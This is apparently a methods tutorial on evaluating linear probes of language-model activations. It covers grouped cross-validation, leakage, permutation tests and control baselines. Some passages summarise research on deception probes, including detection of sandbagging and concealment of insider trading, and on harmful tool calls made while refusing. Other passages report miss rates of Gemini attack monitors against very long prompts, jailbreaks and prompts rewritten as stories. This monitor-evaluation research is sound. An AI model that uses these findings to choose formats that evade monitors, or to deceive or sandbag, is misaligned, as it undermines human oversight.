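| Prompts from one dataset | Author, format and labelling rules | Everyone scanned at one site |

Splitting a group of related prompts between the training and test sets can make the score too high or too low, depending on the group's labels. If every prompt from a template has the same label, the probe can get the answer right just by recognising the template, so the score is too high. Splitting contrast pairs can make the score too low. The two prompts in a pair have similar activations but opposite labels, so a probe trained on one tends to mislabel the other, and without any real signal its accuracy can fall below 50%.

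Linear probes can easily recognise templates. If the prompts from each template form a tight cluster, the probe only has to separate ten points in 8,192 dimensions, one for each template. By Cover's formula, it can do so however the labels are assigned to the templates.

### Decoding labels from watermelons

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages with electrodes on the scalp. Recordings made a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is doing. In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this resemblance alone can raise a decoder's score. They put electrode caps on ten watermelons and recorded each one for more than an hour. For comparison, they used existing recordings of ten people listening to speech.

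They then cut the recordings into segments and labelled them as if they came from three well-known experiments. In the first, a person sees 40 classes of images, each in its own 25-second block. In the second, a person watches 40 one-minute clips, each with one of four emotion labels. In the third, a person hears two speakers during eight six-minute segments and attends to the one on the left or the right. The labels were unrelated to the watermelons or to what the ten people were doing, so no decoder could beat chance on new recordings.

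Xu and colleagues divided each segment into samples of 0.5 to 2 seconds and trained a small neural network to predict the labels. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Labels and source | Chance | Random split of samples | Whole segments held out | Whole subjects held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, watermelons | 2.5 | 88.8 | – | 2.3 |
| Images, people | 2.5 | 69.8 | – | 2.1 |
| Emotions, watermelons | 25 | 88.7 | 24.7 | 24.9 |
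| Emotions, people | 25 | 74.4 | 25.3 | 25.6 |
| Attention, watermelons | 50 | 82.7 | 50.0 | 52.1 |
| Attention, people | 50 | 93.3 | 59.3 | 45.2 |

With a random split, the network could identify which segment a sample came from and assign that segment's label. The image design has only one block per class, so holding out a block would remove all training examples of that class.

The 59.3% for attention in people is 2.3 standard errors above chance, although Xu and colleagues describe the held-out-segment results as at chance level. This may be luck, or slow changes in the signal may outlast the one- or two-minute gaps between segments, so that a neighbouring segment still carries information about the held-out one. Holding out whole subjects rules out the second explanation, and the accuracy then falls to 45.2%.

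Filtering out slow voltage drifts, which carried much of the information about the segment, didn't solve the problem. The network still scored 73% on the watermelon attention labels when given only frequencies between 32 and 45 Hz.

In another version of the held-out-subject test, Xu and colleagues drew the validation samples at random from the training subjects. On the watermelon image labels, accuracy was 80.6% in validation and 2.5% in testing. Nested cross-validation can have the same problem if the outer folds keep templates together but the inner folds don't. The outer score is fair, but the inner loop selects the layer and penalty that are best for recognising templates.

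### The dispute over holding out subjects

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that a classifier meant to diagnose new patients should be tested on people it wasn't trained on. They call this subject-wise splitting, in contrast to record-wise splitting, which divides individual measurements at random. They imagine two healthy people who walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second and two Parkinson's patients who walk at 0.6 and 0.2, with ten measurements of each. A flexible classifier trained on nine measurements of a person can match the tenth to that person's speed and repeat the diagnosis, so its accuracy is 100% under record-wise splitting but roughly 50% under subject-wise splitting.

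The two kinds of splitting also gave different error rates on real data, a set of 10,299 smartphone recordings of 30 people doing six activities such as walking and sitting. With subject-wise splitting, the error rate of a random forest fell from 27% with two people to about 7% with 30 people and 30 folds. With record-wise splitting, it was about 2% throughout.

Real data like these can't show which estimate is more accurate, so Saeb and colleagues also simulated patients and healthy people, then tested the trained classifiers on ten new simulated people. Subject-wise errors were close to the errors on the new people, while record-wise errors were much too low. The gap shrank as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to identify.

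In a review of 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions, 28 had split their data by record rather than by subject. Among the 47 papers that reported a usable figure, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by record and 13.0% for those that split by subject. The papers studied different diseases, so the splitting method may not explain the whole difference. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a more recent review, describes two studies that still pooled repeated observations from all participants and split them at random.

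Max Little, who reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues, objected to it in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). He argued that records can cluster by person and still be independent draws from a mixture of people. In this case a random split is valid, while a split by person gives the training and test sets different distributions. The classifier may then do badly because its training data lack part of the pattern, rather than because record-wise splitting had inflated its score. Little's evidence came from voice recordings of people with Parkinson's disease. The features clustered strongly by person, but the correlation between successive recordings of the same person averaged only 0.06.

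This correlation doesn't settle the matter, because it measures variation around each person's own average. Suppose a feature is the sum of a person's average, with variance $\tau^2$ across people, and independent noise with variance $\nu^2$. Successive recordings of one person are then uncorrelated around that person's average. But if we draw a person at random and take two recordings, their correlation is

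$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\nu^2},$$

which is close to one when people differ a lot and the noise is small. Little's argument is correct for new recordings of the people already in the dataset. For new people, the records are not independent in the sense that matters.

In the same article, Varoquaux bases the choice on how the classifier will be used. If it will diagnose new people, the score must average over people, so all of a person's records belong on one side of the split. If it will follow a known patient over time, the test part should contain that patient's later records. Saeb and colleagues reply that random splitting is wrong even for this second use, since it lets the classifier train on records made after the ones it is tested on.

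Some of Little's warnings apply in either case. Holding out groups leaves fewer of them for training, so the score may underestimate how well a probe trained on all of them would do. The score also varies a lot when there are few groups. Holding out people doesn't remove other confounds. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a classifier can pass a subject-wise test by detecting age. Little suggests trying both kinds of split and looking into any large difference. This is a good habit for probes too, because it takes almost no extra compute. In the watermelon study, lost training data can't explain the difference between the two splits, because there was nothing to learn.

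Whether to hold out whole prompt templates depends on the prompts the probe will be used on. A company that uses a probe to monitor its users should hold out whole templates, since users won't write in the researcher's templates. If the probe will only be used on answers to one fixed form, the form's wording can appear in both the training and test sets.

### How much information related prompts carry

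Related prompts also make error bars too small, even when no group is split. Take $n$ test results, each with variance $\sigma^2$, in equal groups of $m$. Let two results from the same group have correlation $\rho$, and let results from different groups be independent. The sum of the results has $n$ variances and $n(m-1)$ covariances of size $\rho\sigma^2$, so the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

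The factor in brackets is called the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would be equally informative.

Suppose the researcher expands her collection to 1,000 prompts from 20 templates, 50 from each, and the correlation is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8, and the effective sample size is 1,000/10.8, or about 93. If the accuracy is 87%, the binomial standard error for 1,000 prompts is 1.1 points, but the correct one is 3.5 points.

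Writing more prompts from the same 20 templates would barely increase the effective sample size. As $m$ grows, it approaches the number of templates divided by $\rho$, here 100. With 10,000 prompts it would be 99. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 200 templates, five from each, would raise it to 556.

The correlation here is between the probe's results (right or wrong), not between activations, and the researcher can estimate it from the accuracy on each template. If all 1,000 results were independent, the accuracies of the 20 templates would have a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be 15.6 points. In general, if $s^2$ is the variance of the template accuracies and $\sigma^2 = \hat p(1-\hat p)$, then

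$$\rho \approx \frac{s^2-\sigma^2/m}{\sigma^2(1-1/m)}.$$

The correlation can also be negative. A probe that responds only to the topic of a contrast pair gives both halves the same answer, so it is right on one half and wrong on the other. The correlation is then −1, the design effect is zero, and the accuracy is exactly 50% in every sample.

### Grouped folds and the bootstrap over groups

To keep groups together, the researcher assigns templates to folds instead of prompts:

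1. Give every prompt a group label before doing anything else.
2. Divide the ten templates of the original 100 prompts into five folds of two, with both classes in each fold if possible.
3. Train a probe on eight templates and test it on the other two.
4. Repeat this for the other four folds, and average the scores.
5. If an inner loop chooses the layer or penalty, divide the eight training templates in the same way there.

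Suppose this gives 76% (also an invented figure), compared with 87% from random folds. The 76% estimates accuracy on statements in new templates, and the 87% estimates accuracy on new statements in the same ten templates. The 11-point difference suggests that the probe relies partly on the templates, though some of the difference could come from training on only eight of them.

Some groups overlap without one containing the other. If the ten templates each cover the same ten topics, holding out two templates leaves all ten topics in the training set. To test on new templates and new topics together, the researcher can hold out two of each. That leaves 64 prompts for training and four for testing, and she must discard the other 32 in that round.

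*Rift* (2026), a study of deception in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained logistic probes to detect lies about one kind of fact, such as geography, and tested each on two other kinds. All six transfers between domains had an AUROC of 1.000. But every domain used the same template for producing the lies, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template. Splitting by domain tests only whether a probe transfers to new facts. Testing whether it detects anything beyond the template would require lies elicited in a new way.

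To get an error bar that accounts for the groups, the researcher can resample whole groups in the fixed-probe bootstrap. With 20 test templates, she draws 20 with replacement, keeps all the prompts from each template drawn, and recomputes the score from the stored predictions. The interval then reflects the differences between templates without a separate estimate of $\rho$.

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, used this method in a study of harmful tool calls. A tool call is a language model's request to run a function, such as one that filters job applicants. A model sometimes proposes a harmful call while refusing in words. They trained a linear probe at each layer to predict such calls and chose the layer with the best balanced accuracy on a validation set. For each language model, the validation set held 2,560 responses, with 32 for each of 16 scenarios in each of five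 languages.

The probe read the activation at the last token of the input, before the response began, so all 32 responses to one input shared the same activation. The 2,560 responses therefore correspond to only 80 distinct activations per layer. A random split of the responses would have put identical activations on both sides of the split. Bonás and colleagues avoided this by grouping the scenarios into families of related requests and keeping each family, with all its translations and sampled responses, in one part of the data. The 16 validation scenarios formed 11 families.

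For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, only two of 2,560 responses were unsafe, and both came from the same family. The probe's balanced accuracy was 96.9%, but those two responses carry half the weight in that figure. When the 11 families were resampled 10,000 times, 3,491 resamples contained no unsafe response, so their balanced accuracy was undefined. This is about the expected number, because a resample of 11 families leaves out any given family with probability $(10/11)^{11}$, or 35%. In the other resamples, every unsafe response comes from that one family, so even a narrow interval from them is weak evidence, as Bonás and colleagues point out.

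Eleven families would be few even if each contained plenty of unsafe responses. A resample includes only about seven different families on average, so one unusual family can shift the whole interval. With 11 groups, the bootstrap makes the standard error about 5% too small and ignores the uncertainty in estimating it. If the families were equally large and their accuracies roughly normal, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about 91% of the time. Computing one accuracy per family and multiplying the standard error by 2.23, the t-distribution value for 11 groups, would correct this. The correction doesn't account for kinds of request that none of the 11 families includes.

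### Leakage before the split

Leakage occurs when information about the test examples reaches the probe during training. Splitting a group between the training and test sets causes leakage, and processing the full dataset before the split can cause it too.

**Scaling.** If the researcher rescales the activations with means and variances from all 100 prompts, the test prompts influence the scaling slightly. The scaling doesn't use the labels, so the effect is usually small within one dataset, but it can be large when the test prompts come from a different dataset. Rescaling the new dataset by its own means removes any overall shift between the two, which a deployed monitor couldn't do for the first prompt that arrives. Subtracting the means moves every score equally, so it doesn't change AUROC, but it can greatly change accuracy at a fixed threshold. Bonás and colleagues fitted their scaling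 on the training scenarios only.

**Feature selection** on the full dataset leaks the labels, which is much worse than leakage that doesn't involve them. Suppose all 8,192 entries are independent noise and the researcher uses all 100 prompts to pick the 50 entries that best separate the classes. Each of these entries differs between the classes by about 0.6 standard deviations by chance, in both the training and test folds. A difference-of-means probe on the 50 entries would get a cross-validated accuracy of roughly 96%, by a simple normal approximation, when its true accuracy is 50%. Grouped folds don't help if the selection happens before the data is split.

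**Duplicates.** With 90 honest and 10 deceptive responses, a researcher might copy each deceptive response until the classes are equal. If she does this before splitting, almost every deceptive response in a test fold has a copy in the training data, which inflates the score just as duplicates in a bootstrap sample do. She should remove accidental duplicates first, then split the data, and only then copy or paraphrase the training examples. Using class weights in the training loss makes copying unnecessary.

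### The dataset as the largest group

The examples in a dataset usually share an author, a format and a way of assigning labels, as do synthetic positive examples that one language model wrote from one set of instructions. Even a perfect grouped split within the dataset leaves these features the same in the training and test sets. To test whether a probe still works when they differ, researchers can train it on all but one of several datasets and test it on the one left out. A more severe test is to train on a single dataset and test on the others.

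*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained a probe on 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested it on the remaining 20%. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of them. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size it tested, with similar results for linear and nonlinear probes and over a broad range of layers. It takes this agreement as evidence that the signal doesn't depend on the choice of penalty. That is reasonable, but a difference in format between honest and deceptive responses would produce the same agreement.

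Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) held out whole datasets in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They tested probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on kinds of deception absent from the training data, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on evaluations (sandbagging). AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, so probes can transfer between datasets.

Transfer between datasets was much weaker in a later test with a smaller model. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used four of the same group's datasets with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a logistic probe on roleplaying scenarios only and scaled the other three datasets with the means and variances of the roleplaying data, as a deployed monitor would have to. The AUROC was 0.874 for confirming a lie about insider trading, 0.706 for reports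 that conceal insider trading, and 0.606 for sandbagging. In five-fold cross-validation, probes trained on the target datasets scored 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading datasets and 0.869 on sandbagging.

The activations therefore contained the information, but the roleplaying probe used the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars looked for a better direction among the 100 principal components of the roleplaying activations (the directions in which they vary most). When they used labelled target examples to choose the components, a probe trained on roleplaying needed only 8 to 15 of them to raise the AUROC by 0.22 on insider-trading reports and 0.23 on sandbagging. They call this an upper bound because the target dataset was no longer held out. They also had a language model judge which components looked general from the roleplaying examples alone. This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881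 on the reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

It isn't clear why the 2025 probes transferred so much better. The 2025 model was larger, and the training data could differ, since one of the 2025 training sets paired instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive. Yoo and Skapars tested only one model, one layer and one training dataset.

An interval from a single dataset can't warn of such failures. It describes how the score would vary over further samples from that dataset, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The variation between datasets stays the same and doesn't enter the calculation at all. The three transfer scores of Yoo and Skapars have a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.135. Treating them as three independent draws gives a 95% interval of 0.73 ± 0.34 for the average over similar datasets, which is nearly useless, and two of the three are about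 the same insider-trading scenario. (For a claim about language models in general, each model would be a group as well.)

### Changes of format in Gemini's traffic

Kramár and colleagues built such changes into their tests of probes that detect cyber-attack requests to Gemini. No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and every test set also differs in kind from the training and validation data. For example, ordinary traffic for training came from one Google product, and ordinary traffic for validation and testing came from another. Validation used only non-coding prompts from that second product, and testing used only coding prompts.

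The table shows the share of attacks missed by the basic linear probe, which averages over all tokens, and by the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected. The selected probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest.

| Attack prompts | This kind in training data? | Basic linear probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | yes | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Several turns of conversation | yes | 63.3% | 26.3% |
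| Very long | no | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks | no | 70.5% | 2.4% |
| Rewritten as a story by Gemini | no | 47.6% | 42.5% |

In the very long prompts, a harmful request is buried among whole code repositories, so averaging over all tokens dilutes it almost completely. Using the highest-scoring window instead fixes most of this. The results for conversations show that including a kind of prompt in the training data isn't always enough for a probe to do well on it, and the results for stories show that a probe can do well on one new format and badly on another.

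The test sets are also related to each other, because Kramár and colleagues made the jailbreak and story prompts from the short attacks in the test part. This puts no test examples into the training data, but it means the three rows are not independent evidence. If the short attacks were unusually easy, all three results would probably look better.

The percentages published for short attacks are all consistent with a test set of 862 prompts. If the test set is that size, the Wilson interval for the basic probe's 13.7% miss rate is 11.6% to 16.1%. A company relying on this interval would expect to miss about one attack in seven, but it would miss nearly all attacks in very long prompts.

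Training on the missing kind of prompt can help a lot. An attention probe trained without long prompts missed 87.9% of the very long attacks. When long prompts were included, it missed 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much.

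## Telling a real signal from chance and from a trivial one

Even with related prompts kept in the same fold and all choices made within nested cross-validation, a researcher needs a baseline for the probe's score. The usual baseline is 50%, the expected score from guessing when two classes are the same size. But a probe can score far from 50% when there is no signal in the activations, and it can also beat 50% by picking up something trivial, such as prompt length.

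### A rule that scores 0%

On the same 100 prompts, 50 true and 50 false, a rule that ignores the activations and always predicts the more common label in its training set scores 0 out of 100 under leave-one-out cross-validation. Holding out a true prompt leaves 49 true and 50 false ones for training, so the rule predicts "false". The same imbalance makes it predict "true" for every false prompt.

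The same happens with AUROC if the researcher pools the scores from all 100 rounds. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, consider a rule whose score is the share of positive labels in the training set. That share is 49/99 when the held-out prompt is true and 50/99 when it is false. Every true prompt therefore ranks below every false one, and the AUROC is 0. Reversing the sign of the score gives an AUROC of 1, regardless of the data.

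A heavily penalised probe behaves much like this rule. The penalty normally applies to the weights $w$ and not to the threshold term $b$, so a strong penalty shrinks the weights to near zero, while $b$ still reflects the balance of the training labels. When the held-out prompt is true, $b$ is about $\log(49/50)$, or −0.02, and the probe is wrong unless the activation adds more than 0.02 to the score. On random data, Austin and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.23 for logistic regression with an L2 penalty. Random forests and nearest neighbours, which rely less on the overall balance of labels, averaged 0.48. The bias also makes strong penalties look worse than they are, so a researcher who tunes on pooled leave-one-out scores will tend to pick a penalty that is too weak.

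This can be fixed by giving every training set the same balance of classes. Five folds, each with ten true and ten false prompts, do this exactly. For leave-one-out, Austin and colleagues also drop one random training example of the class opposite to the held-out example in each round. On 49 real datasets, this raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Several of the datasets had an AUROC of 0 with ordinary leave-one-out, but none scored below 0.4 after the correction.

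If the folds are exactly balanced and the labels are unrelated to the activations, the expected score is 50%, because each prompt in the test fold is equally likely to be true or false whatever the probe learned from the other folds. But this is an average over many datasets, and the score on a single dataset can be higher or lower by chance.

### Scores below chance with balanced folds

Neuroscientists have often reported decoding accuracies well under 50%, even with balanced designs. *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) showed that cross-validated scores have a lopsided distribution when samples are small and the signal is weak. The most common scores are somewhat above chance, and a long tail reaches far below it.

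The tail arises because the training and test parts divide up a fixed set of examples. With three folds, the difference between the two class means in the full dataset is two-thirds of the difference in the training part plus one-third of the difference in the test part. If the full difference along some direction is only 0.05 and the training difference is 0.30, the test difference must be (0.05 − 0.20) × 3, or −0.45. The classifier learns that the first class has higher values, but in the test part that class has lower values. The same constraint applies to the other folds, so averaging over folds does not remove the problem.

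In a blog post about that paper, also titled *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience*, Etzel (2016) illustrates this with 12 examples from each of two normal distributions, with means of 0.1 and −0.1. In one of three folds, the mean of each class's test examples falls on the wrong side of the boundary, and the classifier gets only one of the eight test examples right. Etzel takes such scores as a sign of a weak signal, not as evidence that the brain encodes the classes backwards. She treats accuracy below about 45% as a warning and recommends checking for mislabelled data, unbalanced folds and folds that cut across sessions or people.

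Truth probes have also scored below chance, for a partly different reason. A researcher trained logistic probes on activations from the language model LLaMA-2-13B, both with its normal weights and with them shuffled. The data included 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated ones, split 80/20 at random. Some of the probes scored below 50%, probably because the labels were balanced within each topic, as they are within a contrast pair. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and the random split puts five true and three false ones in training. The probe may learn that India goes with "true" and then mislabel the two Indian statements left for testing, which are both false.

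Drawing the training and test sets from the full data with replacement, which was one suggested remedy, puts copies of the same statements on both sides of the split. Rerunning cross-validation on a bootstrap sample has the same problem. If 500 training and 100 test statements were drawn this way from each collection of 1,500, about 28% of the test statements would also be in the training set, so a weakly penalised probe would score about 64% even if there were no signal to find. Keeping all the statements about one place on the same side of the split avoids both errors.

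### How a permutation test works

Scores far above 50% also occur by chance. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* reports simulations with recordings of pure Gaussian noise in which the average score was 50% but scores of 60% to 70% were not unusual. Binomial tests and t-tests gave far more false positives than the nominal 5%, because they treat the cross-validated results as independent. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites work by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers scored up to 70% on small two-class datasets with uninformative labels.

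A permutation test avoids these assumptions by measuring what the researcher's own procedure scores when there is no signal:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real labels, including every choice of layer and penalty, and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, leaving the activations as they are.
3. Run the whole procedure again on the shuffled labels, with freshly balanced folds and all the tuning repeated, and record that score.
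4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $m$ shuffled scores.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, and call this number $b$.

The p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

If the labels have no relation to the activations, the real labelling is one more random labelling, so its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $m+1$ scores. It therefore falls in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. The 1 in the numerator counts the real labelling. Without it, a score that beat all the shuffled ones would give a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

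For example, if the real score is 61% and 31 of 999 shuffled runs reach 61%, then $p$ is 32/1,000, or 0.032. A binomial test of 61 correct answers out of 100 would give 0.018. (The shuffled scores are invented.)

Repeating the tuning for each shuffle matters because tuning raises the real score. If the researcher picks the best of 80 layers for the real labels but always uses layer 38 for the shuffled ones, she compares the best of 80 scores with single scores, and noise will often look significant. The nested search over 800 candidates took 20,005 fits, so repeating it for 999 shuffles brings the total to about 20 million, or five to six hours at a millisecond per fit. Fixing the penalty in advance cuts this to about half an hour.

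A permutation test can also miss a real signal. *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* finds that tests based on accuracy are less likely to detect a difference between two groups than tests that measure the difference directly. One possible cause is that accuracy counts a narrow miss the same as a gross error. A researcher who only wants to know whether there is any signal could run the permutation test on the AUROC or the distance between the class means instead. Jamalabadi and colleagues found that such a test is generally more sensitive with two folds than with many, although the scores are often considerably lower, so two folds would be a poor choice for estimating the final probe's accuracy.

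### Shuffling labels when prompts are related

Shuffling labels one prompt at a time assumes that every labelling of the prompts was equally likely. If all prompts from a template share one label, most of these shuffles produce labellings that could never have occurred. They also remove the advantage a probe gets from recognising templates, so the shuffled scores are too low and the real score looks too impressive.

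Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, measured the effect with EEG recordings of 20 people. Ten people saw faces and the other ten saw houses, in 30 trials each. Two-fold cross-validation on the 600 trials gave an accuracy of 82.4%. To see how much of this came from recognising people, the team made new classes that each contained five people from the face group and five from the house group. Over 1,000 such assignments, the average accuracy was 78.5%, with 90% of the scores between 74.6% and 82.2%. So differences between people accounted for most of the 32 points above chance, leaving only about 4 points for the difference between faces and houses.

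The published p-value is just under 0.045, which is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula is justified only if the real labelling could have been one of the shuffles. Here it could not have been, because every shuffle mixed the two groups equally, so the p-value is only approximate.

In a second experiment, people looked at ten different digits and ten different letters, and the classifier had to tell digits from letters. Its results were significant in 16 of 38 recording sessions when the team shuffled single trials, but in only 11 when they kept all the trials for a given digit or letter together. About two sessions would be significant by chance, so some of the signal is real, but shuffling single trials overstated how often it appears.

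The right way to shuffle depends on how labels relate to groups:

- If each group has a single label, shuffle the labels among whole groups.
- If each group is a contrast pair, with one true and one false statement, toss a coin for each pair and swap its two labels if it lands heads.
- If groups contain a mixture of labels, shuffle within each group.

The second and third methods keep the balance that pushes some truth probes' scores below 50%. The shuffled scores then also fall below 50%, so the researcher compares the real score with the right baseline.

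A small number of groups limits how low the p-value can be. With ten templates, five true and five false, there are 252 ways to assign the labels. Reversing every label normally leaves a probe's accuracy unchanged, so the real score ties with at least one other, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. With six templates, three true and three false, there are 20 assignments, and the smallest p-value is 0.1. Even 100% accuracy would then not be significant at the 5% level, and writing more prompts from the same six templates would not help.

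### Testing many layers

If the researcher tests each of 20 layers separately, she has 20 chances of a false positive. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or 0.00498, which becomes 0.0995 when multiplied by 20. Even a layer that beats every shuffled run therefore cannot reach 0.05 after the correction. She would need at least 399 shuffles, none of which matched the real score.

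A correction based on the maximum score needs fewer shuffles and is usually less strict. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels to all the layers and keeps only the highest score. If $A_\ell$ is the real score at layer $\ell$ and $M_j$ is the highest score in shuffle $j$, the corrected p-value for that layer is

$$p_\ell = \frac{1+\#\{j : M_j \ge A_\ell\}}{m+1},$$

where # means "the number of". With 200 shuffles, a layer that beats all 200 maxima gets a corrected p-value of 0.005.

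This method accounts for the correlation between layers without estimating it. Suppose each layer's score has a standard error of 5 points when there is no signal. For one layer chosen in advance, a score of about 58% is significant at the 5% level (one-sided). For 20 layers, Bonferroni raises the threshold to 64%. If the errors at any two layers have a correlation of 0.9, the maximum-score method gives a threshold of about 61%, because 20 nearly identical probes provide far fewer than 20 independent chances of a high score by luck. The method works best when the shuffled scores have the same spread at every layer. Otherwise, the layer with the widest spread produces most of the maxima and determines the threshold for all the others.

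Neither correction is necessary if the researcher chooses the layer inside a nested procedure and repeats the whole procedure with shuffled labels. This gives a single score and a single p-value, which can show that there is a signal somewhere in the layers but not which layers contain it.

### A signal can be real and trivial

Beating shuffled labels shows that the activations have some relation to the labels, but that relation may be small or uninteresting. With 1,000 independent prompts, an accuracy of only 54% gives a p-value below 0.01. If the researcher's false statements are slightly longer than her true ones, a probe that uses only length will pass every permutation test in this section, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link with length.

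To rule out trivial explanations for a probe's performance, a researcher has to compare the probe with a control baseline that contains the trivial source of signal but not the property of interest, and different baselines rule out different explanations.

| Comparison | What a clear lead over it rules out |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Luck and overfitting |
| Control task | Memorising words or names |
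| Same network with random weights | Information that the architecture passes along from the input without any training |
| Text features such as word counts or length | Those features |
| Smaller trained model | What a weaker reader can get from the same prompts |

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 for probes that label the words of a sentence, for instance as nouns or verbs. In a control task, each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can do well only by memorising which label goes with which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the control task, its selectivity is only 2 percentage points, and the 97% is little evidence of anything beyond an ability to memorise.

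For truth probes, the researcher could give each city a random label and train the probe to predict it. If the probe scores 87% on truth and 80% on the random labels, much of its success on truth could come from memorizing cities. This control is informative only if the same cities occur in training and testing. If she holds out whole cities, the probe can't predict the random labels of new cities, so the control score falls to about 50% by design. Grouped folds already prevent the probe from scoring well by memorizing cities, which is what the control is meant to detect.

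A text baseline is the easiest comparison to run. The researcher counts words, characters and punctuation marks in each prompt, trains a logistic regression on the counts using the same folds as the probe, and compares the two sets of predictions with McNemar's test. The researcher should tune the baseline as carefully as the probe. The evaluation-awareness probe of Nguyen and colleagues clearly beat a count of special characters, but it may still rely on other surface features, such as typical phrases from exam questions.

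A trivial signal matters less when the probe is used for monitoring. A probe that detects attacks from a few telltale words still detects them. But a text classifier might do the same without access to the activations, and both will fail once attackers choose other words.

### The dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some voxels appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures because the analysis tested very many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

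*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its trained weights with random ones. It averages the activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews and trains a simple probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probe's cross-validated accuracy is above chance even though the network is untrained.

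A linear probe can detect sentiment even in a network with random weights, because the network still gives each word its own random vector. The average over a sentence is roughly a random mixture of its words' vectors, so "awful" and "wonderful" shift the average differently, and the probe can pick up the difference. The information about sentiment is real, but it comes from the text and not from anything the network computes about sentiment. Given enough sentences, the result would stay significant after any correction for multiple tests.

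The proposed remedy uses the formula of the permutation test, but with random networks in place of random labels. The researcher draws $B$ networks with the same architecture but random weights, runs the same probing procedure on each, and counts how many score at least as high as the trained network. Adding 1 to this count and dividing by $B+1$ gives the p-value. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

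*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tried the test on three tasks, with 100 random networks and ten-fold cross-validation each time:

- **Sentiment.** On 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. The later layers showed a growing lead.
- **Parts of speech.** On 500 sentences, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat the baseline of always guessing the commonest label.
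- **Places.** Probes predicted latitude and longitude from place names, using a small language model called Pythia-160M. Here the random networks kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the randomised layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers improved on the word vectors slightly, and by the last few layers their lead over the random ones was clear.

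In the sentiment test, with 100 random networks and a 5% threshold, at least five random networks must have done as well as the trained one at each layer. This doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Its activations have 768 entries and each probe trained on only 900 sentences, so the probes may have fitted enough noise to hide a moderate advantage. The test also covers only the variation between random networks on one fixed set of sentences. To claim that the trained network would do better on new sentences, the researcher still needs an error bar for the difference.

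The choice of random network determines what the test can show. If the researcher randomises every weight, a probe could score higher on the trained network entirely because of its trained word vectors. Keeping those vectors in the random network rules this out, so any advantage must come from the later layers. A layer with no advantage over its random counterpart may still contain the information. Much of the information about parts of speech, for example, is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

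A random rotation of the activations is a useless baseline for a linear probe with an L2 penalty. The rotation leaves the inner products between activations unchanged, so a probe trained on the rotated activations gets exactly the same score as one trained on the originals, unless the researcher rescales each entry after the rotation.

### A probe for clarifying questions in Llama-3.3-70B

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) combines several of these checks on a dataset almost the same size as the invented one. Jalal-Kamali gave the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 100 mildly awkward requests, such as one to comfort a friend whose father has just died. The model mostly asked for clarification on 42 of them and gave a substantive answer on the other 58. Five other language models assigned these labels by majority vote. The study tested whether a linear probe could predict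 the label from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

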